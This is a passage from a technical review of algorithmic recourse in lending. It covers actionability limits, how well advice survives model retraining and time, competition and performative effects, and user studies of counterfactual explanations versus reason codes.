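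Mutual information can't replace a causal model, however, because it has the same value whether debt falls or rises with income, and it doesn't show which feature affects the other. In the loan example, those two facts raised the required income from $62,600 to $76,800. Arefeen and colleagues tested RealAC on three synthetic and two real datasets, and simulated users' preferences by choosing at random which features each user wanted to keep fixed.

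### People for whom no allowed change works

A search for advice can also fail because none exists. Cheon, Wernerfelt and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, measured how often this happens in three credit datasets. They set only constraints that nobody could reasonably dispute, such as that age can't be lowered and linked columns must stay consistent, and then checked what each refused person could achieve.

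| Dataset | Model | No allowed change works | Changing one feature can work | Only changing two or more can work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC | Logistic regression | 19.1% | 44.4% | 36.6% |
| HELOC | Random forest | 28.1% | 34.6% | 37.4% |
| HELOC | XGBoost | 49.1% | 29.8% | 21.2% |
| German Credit | Logistic regression | 7.4% | 73.4% | 19.2% |
| German Credit | Random forest | 29.1% | 51.4% | 19.4% |
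| German Credit | XGBoost | 15.5% | 65.5% | 19.1% |
| Give Me Some Credit | Logistic regression | 15.6% | 72.4% | 12.0% |
| Give Me Some Credit | Random forest | 0.2% | 93.2% | 6.6% |
| Give Me Some Credit | XGBoost | 11.5% | 76.0% | 12.5% |

The choice of model makes a large difference to whether a refused applicant has any route to approval. On HELOC, about a fifth of the people refused by logistic regression had none, compared with almost half of those refused by XGBoost. A lender that compares the two models only on accuracy wouldn't notice this. The real shares may be higher, since many changes that the constraints allow would still be out of reach for particular people.

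Even a well-built model can leave people unable to change its decision. Cheon and colleagues give an example with two yes/no features, whether someone is 60 or older and whether they have a retirement savings account. Among people 60 or older with an account, 17 repaid and 31 did not. Among those without one, 8 repaid and 21 did not. The most accurate model therefore refuses everyone 60 or older, and opening or closing an account doesn't change the decision.

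Cheon and colleagues also tested the explanations that lenders commonly give. They produced lists of four reasons with SHAP and LIME, two methods that estimate how much each feature contributed to a prediction. A feature is *responsive* if at least one allowed change to it, along with any changes that must follow, would reverse the decision. For HELOC with logistic regression, 75.6% of the SHAP lists and 82% of the LIME lists contained no responsive features.

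Those figures include people whom no single change could have helped, whatever their list named. The next table therefore compares the share of refused people whom a single change could have helped with the share whose list named at least one feature that would work. All figures are for logistic regression.

| Dataset | Had a one-feature route | SHAP named one | LIME named one | SHAP named one after dropping fixed features |
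|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC | 44.4% | 24.4% | 18.0% | 35.3% |
| German Credit | 73.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 33.6% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 72.4% | 54.5% | 44.2% | 68.2% |

On HELOC, SHAP identified a useful feature for about 55% of the people who had one. On German Credit, it identified none for anyone, although almost three quarters of the applicants who were refused could have reversed the decision with one change. Removing features that can't change helped, but many people still didn't get a useful feature.

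These results concern reason codes, not counterfactuals. A valid counterfactual that respects the same constraints would always name a change that works, but none would exist for the people whom no allowed change would help. A method without constraints might hide this problem by suggesting that they become younger.

Cheon and colleagues propose ranking features by a *responsiveness score*, the share of allowed changes to a feature that would reverse the decision. If no feature scores above zero, the lender gives no list and reviews the case. This avoids misleading people, but the score doesn't measure how hard a change is to make. In the loan example, suppose job tenure can rise to 50 years and utilisation can take any whole percentage from 0 to 100. Of the 48 longer job tenures open to the applicant, 35 would get her the loan, for a score of 73%. Only 26 of the 100 other utilisation levels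 would, for a score of 26%. The ranking would therefore put waiting at least fourteen years above repaying $3,500.

### Limits that differ from person to person

Most benchmarks use one list of changeable features for everybody. In *From Universal to Individualized Actionability*, Budde, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) study what happens when each person can rule out some of those features. Their main dataset is a partly synthetic version of German Credit with known causal equations, in which only income, savings, loan amount and loan duration can change.

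The study compared two methods. One, called the oracle, uses the true equations, searches a grid of possible actions for each person and rejects implausible results. The other, iCARMA, is a neural network trained to recommend actions, and it favors plausible results without requiring them. Each person could change a random subset of the four features.

| Features the person can change | Oracle validity | iCARMA validity | iCARMA plausibility |
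|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.54 | 0.99 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.84 | 0.26 |

With one feature available, the oracle found an answer for about one person in five. iCARMA found one for most people, but only about a quarter of its suggestions were plausible, meaning that the changed record was at least as common as the original according to an estimate of the data's density. A lender that checked only validity would conclude that iCARMA worked for most people. The plausibility test is easier to pass for someone whose current record is unusual than for someone whose record is typical.

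The constraints raised the average cost of the oracle's valid recommendations only from 0.057 to 0.077. This average understates the harm because it leaves out the people the constraints hurt most, those for whom the oracle found no valid recommendation.

Budde and colleagues also let people rank the four features by difficulty without ruling any out. With iCARMA, the share of recommendations that included the person's least preferred feature fell from 85% to 3–4%, depending on how steeply the cost rose with difficulty. The oracle still used that feature for 39–49% of people. A ranking is therefore not enough for someone who can't change the last feature on their list, and a lender has to ask about impossible changes separately.

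Budde and colleagues had no representative data, so they drew these preferences at random and assumed that real users would answer truthfully. Applicants' limits are unlikely to be random. For example, someone who can't raise their income because they care for a relative may also be unable to save. In a further simulation, Budde and colleagues gave different demographic groups different sets of changeable features and found gaps in cost and plausibility that the usual analysis would miss. This shows that such gaps can arise, but the size of any real gap would depend on limits that they didn't measure.

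### Advice based on an incomplete application

Benchmarks also assume that the lender has every feature before it gives advice. *Explanations-Driven Active Feature Acquisition for Algorithmic Recourse* (Galwaduge and Samarabandu, 2026) considers an applicant who is refused after giving basic information and then provides more, which takes time or reduces privacy. Its method chooses each question based on how likely the answer is to give the applicant a new way to change the decision. On Adult, it requested an average of three features, compared with about eight for three existing methods. On HELOC, it requested 4 instead of about 18.

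They also offer a guarantee for people who act early. In one setting, at most 20% of those who stop at the approved point should find that the prediction or the advice would have changed once the lender had all their information. This holds with 95% confidence for the group as a whole, but not for each applicant. The guarantee wasn't available for every combination of dataset and method. On Give Me Some Credit, the question-asking method found too few counterfactuals for Galwaduge and Samarabandu to report their average quality.

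The guarantee covers only whether the model's answer would stay the same, so the person may still be unable to follow the advice. Galwaduge and Samarabandu set the cost of each question themselves and treated every feature the method asked for as changeable, except sensitive ones. They checked plausibility with LOF instead of using a causal model, and 63% of the counterfactuals on HELOC passed. In one of their examples, the advice is to raise the number of credit accounts in good standing from 39 to 42, which assumes that opening three more accounts would leave the rest of the borrower's credit file unchanged.

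The experiments also created the missing information artificially, by hiding some columns of complete records. Real applicants choose what to leave out, and someone with an old default has a reason not to mention it. An early explanation could therefore be least reliable for applicants with the most reason to withhold information, and a guarantee calibrated on randomly sampled complete records wouldn't reveal that.

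## Whether advice still holds after the model or the world changes

Benchmarks check advice against the model that produced it, at the same moment. A real applicant needs months to follow the advice, and the lender may have a new model by the time she returns. In the loan example, the lender tells her to cut her card utilisation from 60% to 25%, which brings her score to exactly 0. She repays $3,500. Meanwhile the lender retrains its model on recent loans, and the constant in the score moves from −1.2 to −1.5. She now scores −0.3, and the lender refuses her again. She would have needed a utilisation of 17.5%, which means repaying another $750. (Extra time in her job would help a little, at 0.1 a year.)

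Advice that stops working after the model or the world changes can still have perfect validity on a benchmark. A lender could remove this risk by promising to honour its advice for a fixed period, but otherwise the applicant bears it.

### Retraining the model

Rawal, Kamar and Lakkaraju (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild*, measured how often updating a model invalidates earlier advice. They trained a model on one dataset and computed advice for the people it rejected. They trained a second model, of the same type and with the same settings, on a later or corrected dataset and counted how many of the suggested profiles it rejected. The table shows these failures for the method by Wachter and colleagues.

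| Model | Bail decisions, 1978 to 1980 | Student grades, Jordan to Kuwait | German Credit, original to corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 98.3% | 66.0% | 3.9% |
| Random forest | 0.7% | 76.5% | 36.8% |
| XGBoost | 0.5% | 57.1% | 23.7% |
| Linear support vector machine | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Small neural network | 91.4% | 50.0% | No advice found |
| Larger neural network | 0.1% | 30.3% | 0% |

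These failures did not show up in the models' accuracy. On the bail data, the logistic regression's accuracy rose from 94% to 95.4% while nearly all of its advice stopped working. Rawal and colleagues could test a causal method only on German Credit, where its advice failed in 0% of cases with logistic regression and 96% with a random forest.

The results show that advice can fail on a large scale, but they don't reliably indicate how often a lender's advice would fail. The student datasets have only 129 and 122 records, and no student would be assessed by both models. Most of the bail models were at least 94% accurate, far better than Guidotti's models of home equity credit. The German Credit comparison is closest to real lending, but it reflects a one-off correction to the data, whereas a lender would usually retrain on newer loans.

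Advice can also fail when the data barely change. *Coverage-Validity-Aware Algorithmic Recourse* (2023) cites experiments in which some advice stopped working after researchers retrained the model from different random starting weights or with one record left out.

### The price of a safety margin

The counterfactual that requires the smallest change is fragile because it lies right at the decision boundary, where any tightening of the model invalidates it. Rawal and colleagues prove that, if the boundary moves by a small random amount, advice that requires less change is on average at least as likely to fail as advice that requires more. For linear models whose boundary shifts against the applicant by δ, they give the share of suggestions that fail as 1 − e^(−ρδ), where 1/ρ is the average distance of the suggestions beyond the old boundary. For example, if suggestions score 0.1 above the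 threshold on average and the threshold rises by 0.3, about 95% of them fail.

A lender can ask for more than the minimum. Suppose that the constant in the loan score is equally likely to rise or fall before the applicant returns, and that its change follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.2. If nothing else changes, her options are:

| Target utilisation | Debt to repay | Score today | Chance of a second refusal |
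|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | $3,500 | 0 | 50% |
| 22.5% | $3,750 | 0.1 | 31% |
| 20% | $4,000 | 0.2 | 16% |
| 17.5% | $4,250 | 0.3 | 7% |
| 15% | $4,500 | 0.4 | 2% |

The first extra $250 lowers the risk by 19 percentage points, and the last lowers it by about 4. The best target depends on the applicant. Someone who can repay only $3,800 might give up if told to repay $4,500, although $3,750 would give her a 69% chance. A lender that shows her one target makes this choice for her, and most methods return a single target.

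Methods for robust recourse choose the margin by calculation. ROAR, which *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse* (2021) introduced as the first method designed to survive changes to the model, looks for advice that works under the worst model in a set around the current one. In the loan example, suppose the lender wants to allow for a 10% change in every weight and in the constant. The worst case for the applicant is

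0.045 × income − 0.044 × utilisation + 0.09 × years − 1.32.

With an income of 40 and two years in the job, she reaches 0 at a utilisation of 15%, so protecting against every such change costs her $1,000 more than the minimum. For nonlinear models, ROAR applies the same idea to a linear approximation.

More recent work refines the calculation or changes the set of models for which advice should hold. *Optimal Robust Recourse with $L^p$-Bounded Model Change* (2025) keeps ROAR's formulation, limits the overall size of the change in the model's parameters, and compares its algorithms with ROAR and with RBR, a method designed for changes in the data. *ElliCE* aims to give advice that holds across the Rashomon set, meaning all the models that fit the data almost equally well. It approximates this set with an ellipsoid, so a formula can give the worst prediction directly, without the computationally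 heavy solvers that some earlier methods use. This approach also covers more than the immediate surroundings of one model.

Each guarantee holds only if the new model falls inside the chosen set. The Rashomon set suits a lender that retrains on similar data and ends up with a different but equally good model. If a recession changes who repays, the new model may fit the old data badly and fall outside the set. The constant changed by 25%, from −1.2 to −1.5, so the 10% guarantee does not cover it. The applicant who reached 15% would still pass, with a score of 0.1, because the other weights did not also change in ways that lower her score.

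Robust advice can also be impossible to follow. In the benchmark by Ahmed and colleagues, ROAR and RBR produced counterfactuals that changed age and sex.

### Following advice imperfectly

The applicant may also miss the target herself. If she lowers her utilisation to 27% instead of 25%, her score is −0.08 and the lender refuses her, even though she did 94% of what it asked.

PROBE, the method in *Probabilistically Robust Recourse* (2022), lets the user set the highest acceptable chance that small random errors will make the advice fail. On Adult, the researchers tested each suggestion with 10,000 random errors and found that the average failure rate stayed within the target, but lower failure rates required larger changes. The guarantee applies only when the search finds a suggestion that works. The search found none for most people when Ahmed and colleagues ran PROBE on Adult with a neural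 network.

PROBE adds the same amount of noise to every suggestion. Xuan, Sokol and colleagues (2025) argue in *Perfect Counterfactuals in Imperfect Worlds* that longer plans leave more room for error, because people can go wrong at each step. Suppose the applicant repays her debt in four instalments, and each adds a typical error of 2 points to her utilisation. If the errors are independent, the typical total error is 2 × √4 = 4 points. A lender that planned for one error of 2 points and set the target 2 points lower would expect her to fail 16% of the time, when the actual rate would be 31%.

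Xuan and colleagues also treat some errors in following advice as more likely than others. If income and savings usually rise together in the data, their noise model assigns a higher probability to errors that keep this pattern. Their method, ROSE, plans a series of steps and accounts for their order, because an early error changes where the next step starts. In tests on three datasets against seven other methods, it did well on robustness and on keeping the number of changes small. The tests generated errors from a formula and did not measure how far people strayed from advice they had been given.

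### The passage of time

A person's circumstances can change even if the model stays the same. Suppose the applicant takes a year to repay $3,500, but higher prices meanwhile add $500 to her card balance. Her utilisation is 30% when she returns, and her score is −0.1 even with the extra year in her job. If the lender had told her to reach 25% utilisation rather than to repay $3,500, she would have known to repay the extra $500 as well.

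De Toni, Teso and colleagues (2024), in *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse*, study this problem with causal models in which features change at each time step. They prove that advice tailored to one individual cannot be optimal for a future date unless the future contains no randomness. Advice for a group of similar people stays optimal if the world is stable, meaning its averages and variability don't change. For any fixed safety margin, some combination of trend and delay will make the advice fail.

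They also reject computing new advice when the person returns, because that advice takes time to follow too. Instead, their method forecasts a range of possible future features for the person and looks for an action that works across that range.

One study tested a forecasting method on Adult, COMPAS and a loan dataset, after adding artificial trends such as fluctuating incomes. The forecasting method and the existing methods all learned from data up to step 50. On the loan data, the existing methods' advice worked for 78% to 92% of people at step 50 but only 7% to 39% at step 100. The forecasting method's advice worked for 82% at step 50 and 72% at step 100. But the standard deviation of the 72% figure across ten runs was 41 percentage points, close to the largest possible for that average, so the method must have worked for nearly everyone in some runs and for very few in others.

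On the other two datasets, forecasting did no better than the best existing method at step 100. It scored 96% against 97% on Adult and 78% against 87% on COMPAS, where the forecast had underestimated the trend.

### Competition for limited places

Advice can fail without any change to the model or the applicant if the number of places is limited. Suppose a lender makes exactly 100 loans a month, and last month the hundredth-best score was 0. It tells everyone it refused how to reach 0. This month, 95 new applicants score above 0, and 40 earlier applicants return with scores of exactly 0. They compete for the remaining five loans, so only one in eight gets a loan, though all 40 followed the advice.

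Fonseca, Bell and colleagues (2023) simulated this situation in *Setting the Right Expectations*. They started with 100 applicants and, at each of 50 steps, gave out 10 places and added 8 to 12 new applicants. They ran each version 20 times. They measured recourse reliability, the share of people who got a place after reaching the previous threshold by acting on advice. Reliability was close to zero when about half or more of the refused applicants acted on the advice at each step and newcomers nearly filled the places.

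In another version, where people could do more or less than the advice asked, the threshold fell if there were fewer newcomers than places. The advice then worked, but people had made more effort than necessary. Thresholds rarely stayed stable in any version. The applicants were artificial, with two random features each, so the simulation shows how competition undermines advice but not how much it would at a particular institution. Competition matters most for university admissions and hiring, and less for a lender that can fund everyone who passes a fixed threshold.

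Ceccon, Radanović and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse*, made the simulation more realistic by letting people give up, delay, or fail to make difficult changes. Advice to reach the latest threshold had a reliability of about 0.4. They then trained a program by trial and error to choose a higher target, aiming to keep the advice valid for a chosen number of steps. This worked better than adding a fixed margin, but the higher targets meant that fewer people managed to follow the advice, especially when it had to last longer. They call this validity guaranteed, but acknowledge that no theory ensures that the training will reach a good solution, so the guarantee amounts to a high success rate in the simulation.

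### When many people follow the same advice

When people act on advice, their updated records become training data for the next model. *Endogenous Macrodynamics in Algorithmic Recourse* (Altmeyer, Dobiczek and colleagues, 2023) simulated 50 rounds of this process. In each round, 5% of the people with an unfavourable prediction received advice and followed it exactly, and then the model was retrained on the updated data. On a credit card default dataset, the model's F-score, a measure of accuracy, fell by more than 10 points. On one artificial dataset, the first and last models gave different predictions for nearly 25% of people.

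In an illustration by Altmeyer and colleagues, approval becomes easier over time. The bank lends to more people, who are less creditworthy on average, and it may respond by ending the advice. This result assumes that the bank treats everyone who followed the advice as a good borrower, which the researchers acknowledge may be too simple. In practice, the bank would eventually learn who repaid. Requiring a higher predicted probability before advice counts as valid reduced the damage, though less clearly on real datasets than on artificial ones. This safety margin can therefore protect the bank as well as the applicant.

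Fokkema, Garreau and van Erven (2023) take repayment into account in *The Risks of Recourse in Binary Classification*. They prove that advice makes even the most accurate possible model less accurate, because it moves people to the decision boundary, where the outcome is most uncertain. Suppose a lender refuses 1,000 applicants who each have a 10% chance of repaying. It makes 100 errors, the people who would have repaid. If all 1,000 follow advice to the boundary and their chances rise to 50%, the lender approves them all and makes 500 errors. If the changes are only cosmetic and their chances stay at 10%, it makes 900 errors.

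The theorem treats refusing a good borrower and lending to someone who defaults as equally bad, so it sets the approval boundary at a 50% chance of repayment. A lender usually loses far more from a default and would require a higher chance. If it required 90%, and the 1,000 applicants truly reached that level, 100 would default and the total number of errors would not change. Genuine improvement is therefore less of a threat to lenders than the theorem suggests, but cosmetic changes remain a threat. Fokkema and colleagues show that a lender expecting cosmetic changes can tighten its model in advance to cancel their effect. Applicants then have to make the changes just to get the decision they would have received anyway.

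König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, work out when advice survives its own popularity. Let X be a person's features after acting on advice, L the true outcome (such as whether the person repays) and A the action the advice led them to take, if any. The advice stays valid if

A is independent of L, given X.

For advice to hold after retraining, people who followed it must be as likely to repay as people who already had the same features. If they are less likely to repay, the next model will learn from both groups and rate everyone with those features lower.

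König and colleagues give the example of a company whose model favours job applicants with a master's degree in software engineering or a lot of activity on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. A degree teaches skills, so it remains a useful signal even if many applicants earn one. GitHub activity is a result of skill, but people can fake it with tools that post code automatically. If many do, the next model will learn to ignore GitHub activity, and applicants who followed advice to increase theirs will have wasted their effort.

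Advice to change only causes can also fail if the model's decision depends on effects. In another of their examples, 55% of people who already have a degree are qualified. The model refuses only people with neither a degree nor GitHub activity, and the missing activity is a sign of low independence. If these people earn degrees, only about 18% of them become qualified. Once they make up a third of degree holders, only about 43% of all degree holders are qualified. That is below the 50% threshold, so the new model refuses everyone with a degree, including people who already had one.

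König and colleagues show that this second problem disappears under certain conditions, for example if the hidden influences on a person change between applications. In their simulations, advice limited to causes kept its acceptance rate in every setting. When they trained a new model on data that included people who had followed the advice, acceptance under standard counterfactuals dropped sharply, by nearly 80% in a setting based on college grades. They had deliberately made effects easier to change than causes, so the drop shows how badly standard advice can fail but may not be typical. Their theory also assumes that no hidden factor influences several features at once.

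In the loan example, repaying the card debt makes the applicant a better borrower if the debt itself causes defaults by leaving less money for the loan after interest payments. If high utilisation is mainly a sign of unstable finances, moving $3,500 to a loan from a relative lowers her utilisation without changing her risk, though her file looks the same as if she had repaid the debt.

### Data that could test this

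Nearly all of this evidence comes from simulations. Where researchers used real records, they simulated the advice, the response or the trend. De Toni and colleagues note that banks have records of people who reapplied but rarely share them. Useful data would need to include the features the lender's model uses, both frequently changing ones, such as card spending, and rarely changing ones, such as collateral. Outside sources such as government statistics would help identify trends.

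For advice in particular, the records would also have to show what the lender told each person and when, which version of the model it used, what the person changed, and what the lender decided next. They would need to include people who never reapplied and, for comparison, some refused applicants who received no advice.

A lender with such records could test the condition of König and colleagues directly by adding a yes/no column for whether each borrower had qualified by following advice, and checking whether that column improved its predictions of repayment. If the column did, some of the lender's earlier advice would probably stop working under the next model. The lender would see repayment only for people it approved, so it would have to approve some of those who followed the advice before it could run this test.

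## What experiments with people show about understanding and action

Without a lender's files, researchers can still test whether people can understand and use a counterfactual. They show counterfactuals to some participants and something else to others, then compare what the groups do next. The decisions are invented, and most participants are crowd workers, who do short paid tasks online. Some experiments measure performance, such as correct predictions or successful applications, while others ask people how satisfied they are or how much they trust the system. The two kinds of result often disagree, and only performance can show that people understood the explanation.

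### Learning how a model behaves

In *Let's go to the Alien Zoo*, Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2023) used a browser game to compare counterfactuals with no explanation. Players fed a pack of ten aliens, choosing up to six leaves from each of five plants. A hidden model made the pack grow or shrink, and players had twelve rounds to work out which diet suited it. After every second round, all players saw a summary of their last two choices. One group also saw, for each choice, a mixture of leaves that would have led to a better result.

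In the first experiment, the pack grew with the amount of plant 2, but only if the player also chose one or two leaves of plant 4 and at least four of plant 5. Of the 39 players analyzed, all 19 who saw no counterfactuals finished with two aliens, the fewest the game allows. The packs of the 20 who saw them grew, and the difference between the groups was statistically significant from the ninth round on. The second experiment, with 43 players, used an easier rule that involved only plants 2 and 4. Some players without counterfactuals made progress, but the group with them did better from the fifth round on. In both experiments, the gap was about 1.5 standard deviations or more once it appeared.

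A player could do well in this game by copying the suggested mixture without working out the rule. Kuhl and colleagues also asked players afterwards which plants had mattered. With the harder rule, players who had seen counterfactuals classified 3.0 of the five plants correctly, against 1.9 for the others and 2.5 expected from guessing. With the easier rule, the scores were 3.2 and 3.0, no real difference, although the two groups' packs differed greatly in size. Counterfactuals clearly helped people get a good result, but the evidence that they helped people understand why is weaker.

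The timing also matters for recourse, because a refused loan applicant would usually get one explanation. In the game, the groups differed only after players had received feedback four times with the harder rule and twice with the easier one. There was no reliable benefit after one round.

#### Closest or plausible

Much of the technical work described earlier tries to make counterfactuals resemble the training data. *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer* (Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer, 2022) used the same game to test whether this helps people. One group saw the closest mixture that would have done better, while the other saw only mixtures that occurred in the training data, found with the nearest-case search described in the section on computation.

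Kuhl and colleagues expected plausible counterfactuals to teach people more than the closest ones, because plausible ones show what the data look like. But among the 74 players in the analysis, those who saw the closest counterfactuals had larger packs in the last two rounds, by 0.7 and 1.1 standard deviations. The groups did not differ in decision time or in the number of plants they classified correctly, and only the plausible group did better than guessing when asked which plants mattered. The closest counterfactuals again gave players an advantage in feeding the aliens but not in describing the rule.

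Kuhl and colleagues suggest that a small change is easier to think about, and that people may find a counterfactual plausible when it resembles what they actually did. A near miss may also motivate them. I would not read the result as a case against plausibility in lending. Nobody has expectations about alien diets, so no suggestion could seem absurd to a player in the way that sixteen years in a job would to a 24-year-old. Kuhl and colleagues also deliberately cut the training data from 3.3 million records to about 11,000 so that the two kinds of counterfactual would differ. With a lender's full records, the nearest real case would often be closer to the applicant.

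The quality checks also removed players unevenly, excluding 10 of the 50 in the closest group and 16 of the 50 in the plausible group. If the plausible counterfactuals made more people give up and click at random, excluding those players hid part of the effect. The checks could also have created some of the effect if they happened to remove more weak players from one group than the other.

#### Counterfactuals against causal explanations

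*Features of Explainability* (Warren, Keane and Byrne, 2022) tested understanding more directly than the Alien Zoo, where participants have a goal to reach. It measured whether people could predict a system's decisions after the explanations had stopped. Its 127 participants used a simulated app that judged whether someone was over the legal alcohol limit for driving, based on units drunk, weight, drinking time, sex and whether the stomach was full. They judged 40 cases, seeing the right answer after each one, and then another 40 with no feedback.

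The three groups differed only in the text that came with the feedback. One group read a counterfactual explanation, that John would have been under the limit with three units instead of four. Another read a causal explanation, that he was over the limit because he drank four. The control group read only that he was over the limit.

| Text shown with the feedback | People | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
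| Counterfactual | 41 | 63.6% |
| Causal explanation | 43 | 61.4% |
| Outcome only | 43 | 59.0% |

Only the gap between the first and last rows was statistically reliable, and it was about two more correct answers in every 40. Someone who always guessed would score 50%, so even the best group had learned little about the app. The lead was also no larger in the second phase than in the first, so people's understanding did not keep growing after they read 40 counterfactuals.

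Warren and colleagues also found that people did better on the yes/no features (sex and full stomach) than on the numerical ones, and that only the yes/no features improved between the two phases. They point out that no counterfactual method gives priority to such features. But the pattern was the same in all three groups, including the one that saw no explanation, so it shows that people learn simple features more easily, not that counterfactuals about them explain better. The number of distinct values seems to matter more than the type of feature, since accuracy was lowest for drinking time, which had 60 values, and higher for units, which had four.

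Celar and Byrne (2023) used the same task and found that people made better decisions of their own with counterfactuals than with causal explanations. Kuhl and colleagues cite two studies that found no benefit. In one, by Dai and colleagues, people predicted and diagnosed equally well with counterfactuals and with plain descriptions. In the other, by Lim and colleagues, people who saw what-if explanations did no better than people who saw none. Kuhl and colleagues explain the difference by pointing out that people in the Alien Zoo act, see the result and try again, whereas Lim's participants read a series of explanations and then took a test.

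### Acting on an explanation

Recourse requires more of people than prediction does, because they have to turn an explanation into a plan that fits circumstances the model has no information about. *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach* (Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos, 2025) reports three experiments designed around this problem.

Participants played career counsellors to students who had been rejected for an internship and given an explanation. Each student's résumé rated four skills from zero to five stars. The counsellor could choose up to four courses from a three-semester timetable, and each course added one star. A logistic regression then decided the student's new application. Participants aimed to get the student accepted in as few semesters as possible, because the students were struggling to pay rent. A successful plan earned a bonus of ten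 cents if it took one semester, five cents if it took two and one cent if it took three. In these tasks, the fastest successful plan took two semesters.

In the first experiment, half of the explanations were counterfactuals, which listed the star ratings of the nearest résumé that would have succeeded. The other half were reason codes, which ranked the three skills that counted most. Every participant saw both kinds. In half of the tasks, the timetable fitted the counterfactual, so a student could finish the listed courses in two semesters. In the other half, the listed courses took three semesters, although one other combination would have worked in two.

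The model's weights show how a clash can arise. One more star adds 0.8 to the score in the most important skill, and 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 in the others. Suppose a student is 2.1 short and each skill has at most one course a semester. Two courses in the top skill and one in the second add exactly 2.1. But if the top skill is offered only in the second and third semesters, the student has to wait until the third to finish. One course in the top skill, two in the second and one in the third also add 2.1 (0.8 + 1.0 + 0.3), and the student can finish them in two semesters. A student who has seen only the first combination has no hint that the second exists, while a ranked list at least shows where to look for a substitute.

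Upadhyay and colleagues expected counterfactuals to get more students accepted and reason codes to produce faster plans when the timetable clashed, but only the second prediction was right. The table also covers their two follow-up experiments, in which they looked for something better than reason codes.

| Experiment | People | Explanation | Accepted | Semesters, timetable fits | Semesters, timetable clashes |
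|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | One counterfactual | 78.5% | 2.00 | 2.90 |
| 1 | 100 | Reason codes | 77.2% | 2.08 | 2.47 |
| 2 | 100 | Bar chart of weights | 81.0% | 2.09 | 2.62 |
| 2 | 100 | Reason codes | 79.2% | 2.06 | 2.52 |
| 3 | 102 | Two counterfactuals | 88.1% | 2.00 | 2.95 |
| 3 | 102 | Reason codes | 72.3% | 2.01 | 2.36 |

#### One counterfactual

Acceptance rates in experiment 1 were practically the same, with an effect size of 0.06 on a scale where 0.1 is small, 0.3 medium and 0.5 large. Counterfactuals led to later acceptance when the timetable clashed (effect size 0.61) and slightly earlier acceptance when it fitted (0.38).

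Every successful plan took either two or three semesters, so the share that took three can be calculated from the average. In the clashing tasks, about 90% of the successful plans based on counterfactuals took three semesters, compared with 47% of those based on reason codes. The averages leave out plans that failed. With reason codes, 77% of plans in the clashing tasks succeeded, so about 41% of all plans succeeded in two semesters. If the acceptance rate for counterfactuals in those tasks was near its overall level, about 8% of all plans based on counterfactuals succeeded in two semesters.

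Participants' comments fit these numbers. Most people who were given a counterfactual followed it closely. Those given reason codes wrote more about time, and many of them moved to the next skill on the list when the top one fell behind schedule.

More than a fifth of the plans in this experiment failed, although copying the advice would have succeeded every time. Every counterfactual was valid, so a benchmark would have recorded a validity of 100%, and a student could always complete the listed courses within the timetable. Some participants explained that they had dropped a course that ran late and guessed at a replacement.

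#### Bar charts and pairs of counterfactuals

Experiment 2 replaced the counterfactual with a bar chart showing how much each skill counted. Acceptance did not differ reliably between the chart and the reason codes, but when there was a clash, plans made with the chart took slightly longer (effect size 0.27). Seeing that one skill counted nearly twice as much as the next made some people insist on it even when it ran late. The difference in length came from participants who said they enjoy effortful thinking. They took 2.60 semesters with the chart and 2.45 with the reason codes, while the others did about equally badly with both.

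In experiment 3, participants saw two counterfactuals side by side. Acceptance rose to 88.1%, nearly 16 points above reason codes, with an effect size of 0.51. The experiment added a third kind of timetable, in which only one of the two counterfactuals fitted into two semesters. People mostly spotted the one that fitted and took 2.13 semesters, against 2.34 with reason codes. When neither fitted, they usually followed one anyway and took 2.95 semesters, the slowest result in any of the experiments. Some wrote that they had no choice. Two suggestions are therefore better than one only when at least one suits the person, and a method that picks both from the same model and data can't check that.

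#### How far this favours reason codes

The reason codes in these experiments were unusually good. The model had four features, the list named three of them in order, and a course could improve any of them. The lists that Cheon and colleagues tested on credit data often named nothing useful, so a participant could not have planned with them. The comparison is fair to counterfactuals in one way, because both explanations were accurate, but it is weak evidence about the codes that lenders send.

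The two explanations also differ in what happens when people make mistakes: someone who follows a counterfactual but ignores her own circumstances is still accepted, though late, while someone given a list who picks the wrong substitute is refused again. A refusal cost participants a few cents in the experiment, but a real applicant may lose months. In Experiment 3, the explanation that led to the slowest plans in a clash also had by far the highest acceptance rate, so the trade-off between speed and acceptance is hard to avoid. Which explanation is better depends on whether a delay or another refusal would hurt the person more.

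### Changing the form of the explanation

If a single recipe is too rigid, a designer can loosen it by giving ranges, or by letting people steer the search.

#### Ranges instead of single values

With a range, the applicant in the loan example might learn that she would qualify with a utilisation between 15% and 25%. This gives her some slack and shows her more of the model. *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) tested ranges in an experiment with 236 crowd workers, who estimated house prices in the Netherlands with the help of a random forest. Each worker saw the model's prediction alone, or with SHAP importance scores, a single-value counterfactual or a range. The counterfactuals described how the house would have to differ for the predicted price to be €50,000 lower.

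In the first 20 trials, participants saw the prediction and the explanation and estimated the true price. Compared with the group without an explanation, the range group's error was 0.16 lower on a standardised scale, which just reached statistical significance. The single-value group's error was 0.12 lower, which narrowly missed it. This is not evidence that ranges work better than single values. The two groups differed by only 0.04, and Röber and colleagues report in their discussion that the types of explanation did not differ significantly, although they write in their abstract that the results clearly show the superiority of ranges.

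The next 20 trials are a better test of whether people understood the model, because participants had to predict its output themselves. No group did reliably better than the others. In the last 30 trials, participants chose whether to let the model estimate the price or estimate it themselves, and the range group chose the model more often than the group without explanations. The fitted coefficient of 3.99 would multiply a person's odds of choosing the model by about 54, which makes sense only if many people chose it nearly always or hardly ever. When Röber and colleagues hid three of the ten features, the difference between these groups disappeared.

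They treat this choice as a measure of trust. Participants tended to make larger errors on their own than when they followed the model, so relying on it was mostly sensible in this task. But the experiment never varied the model's accuracy, so it can't show whether people given ranges would also have followed an inaccurate model.

#### Who controls the search

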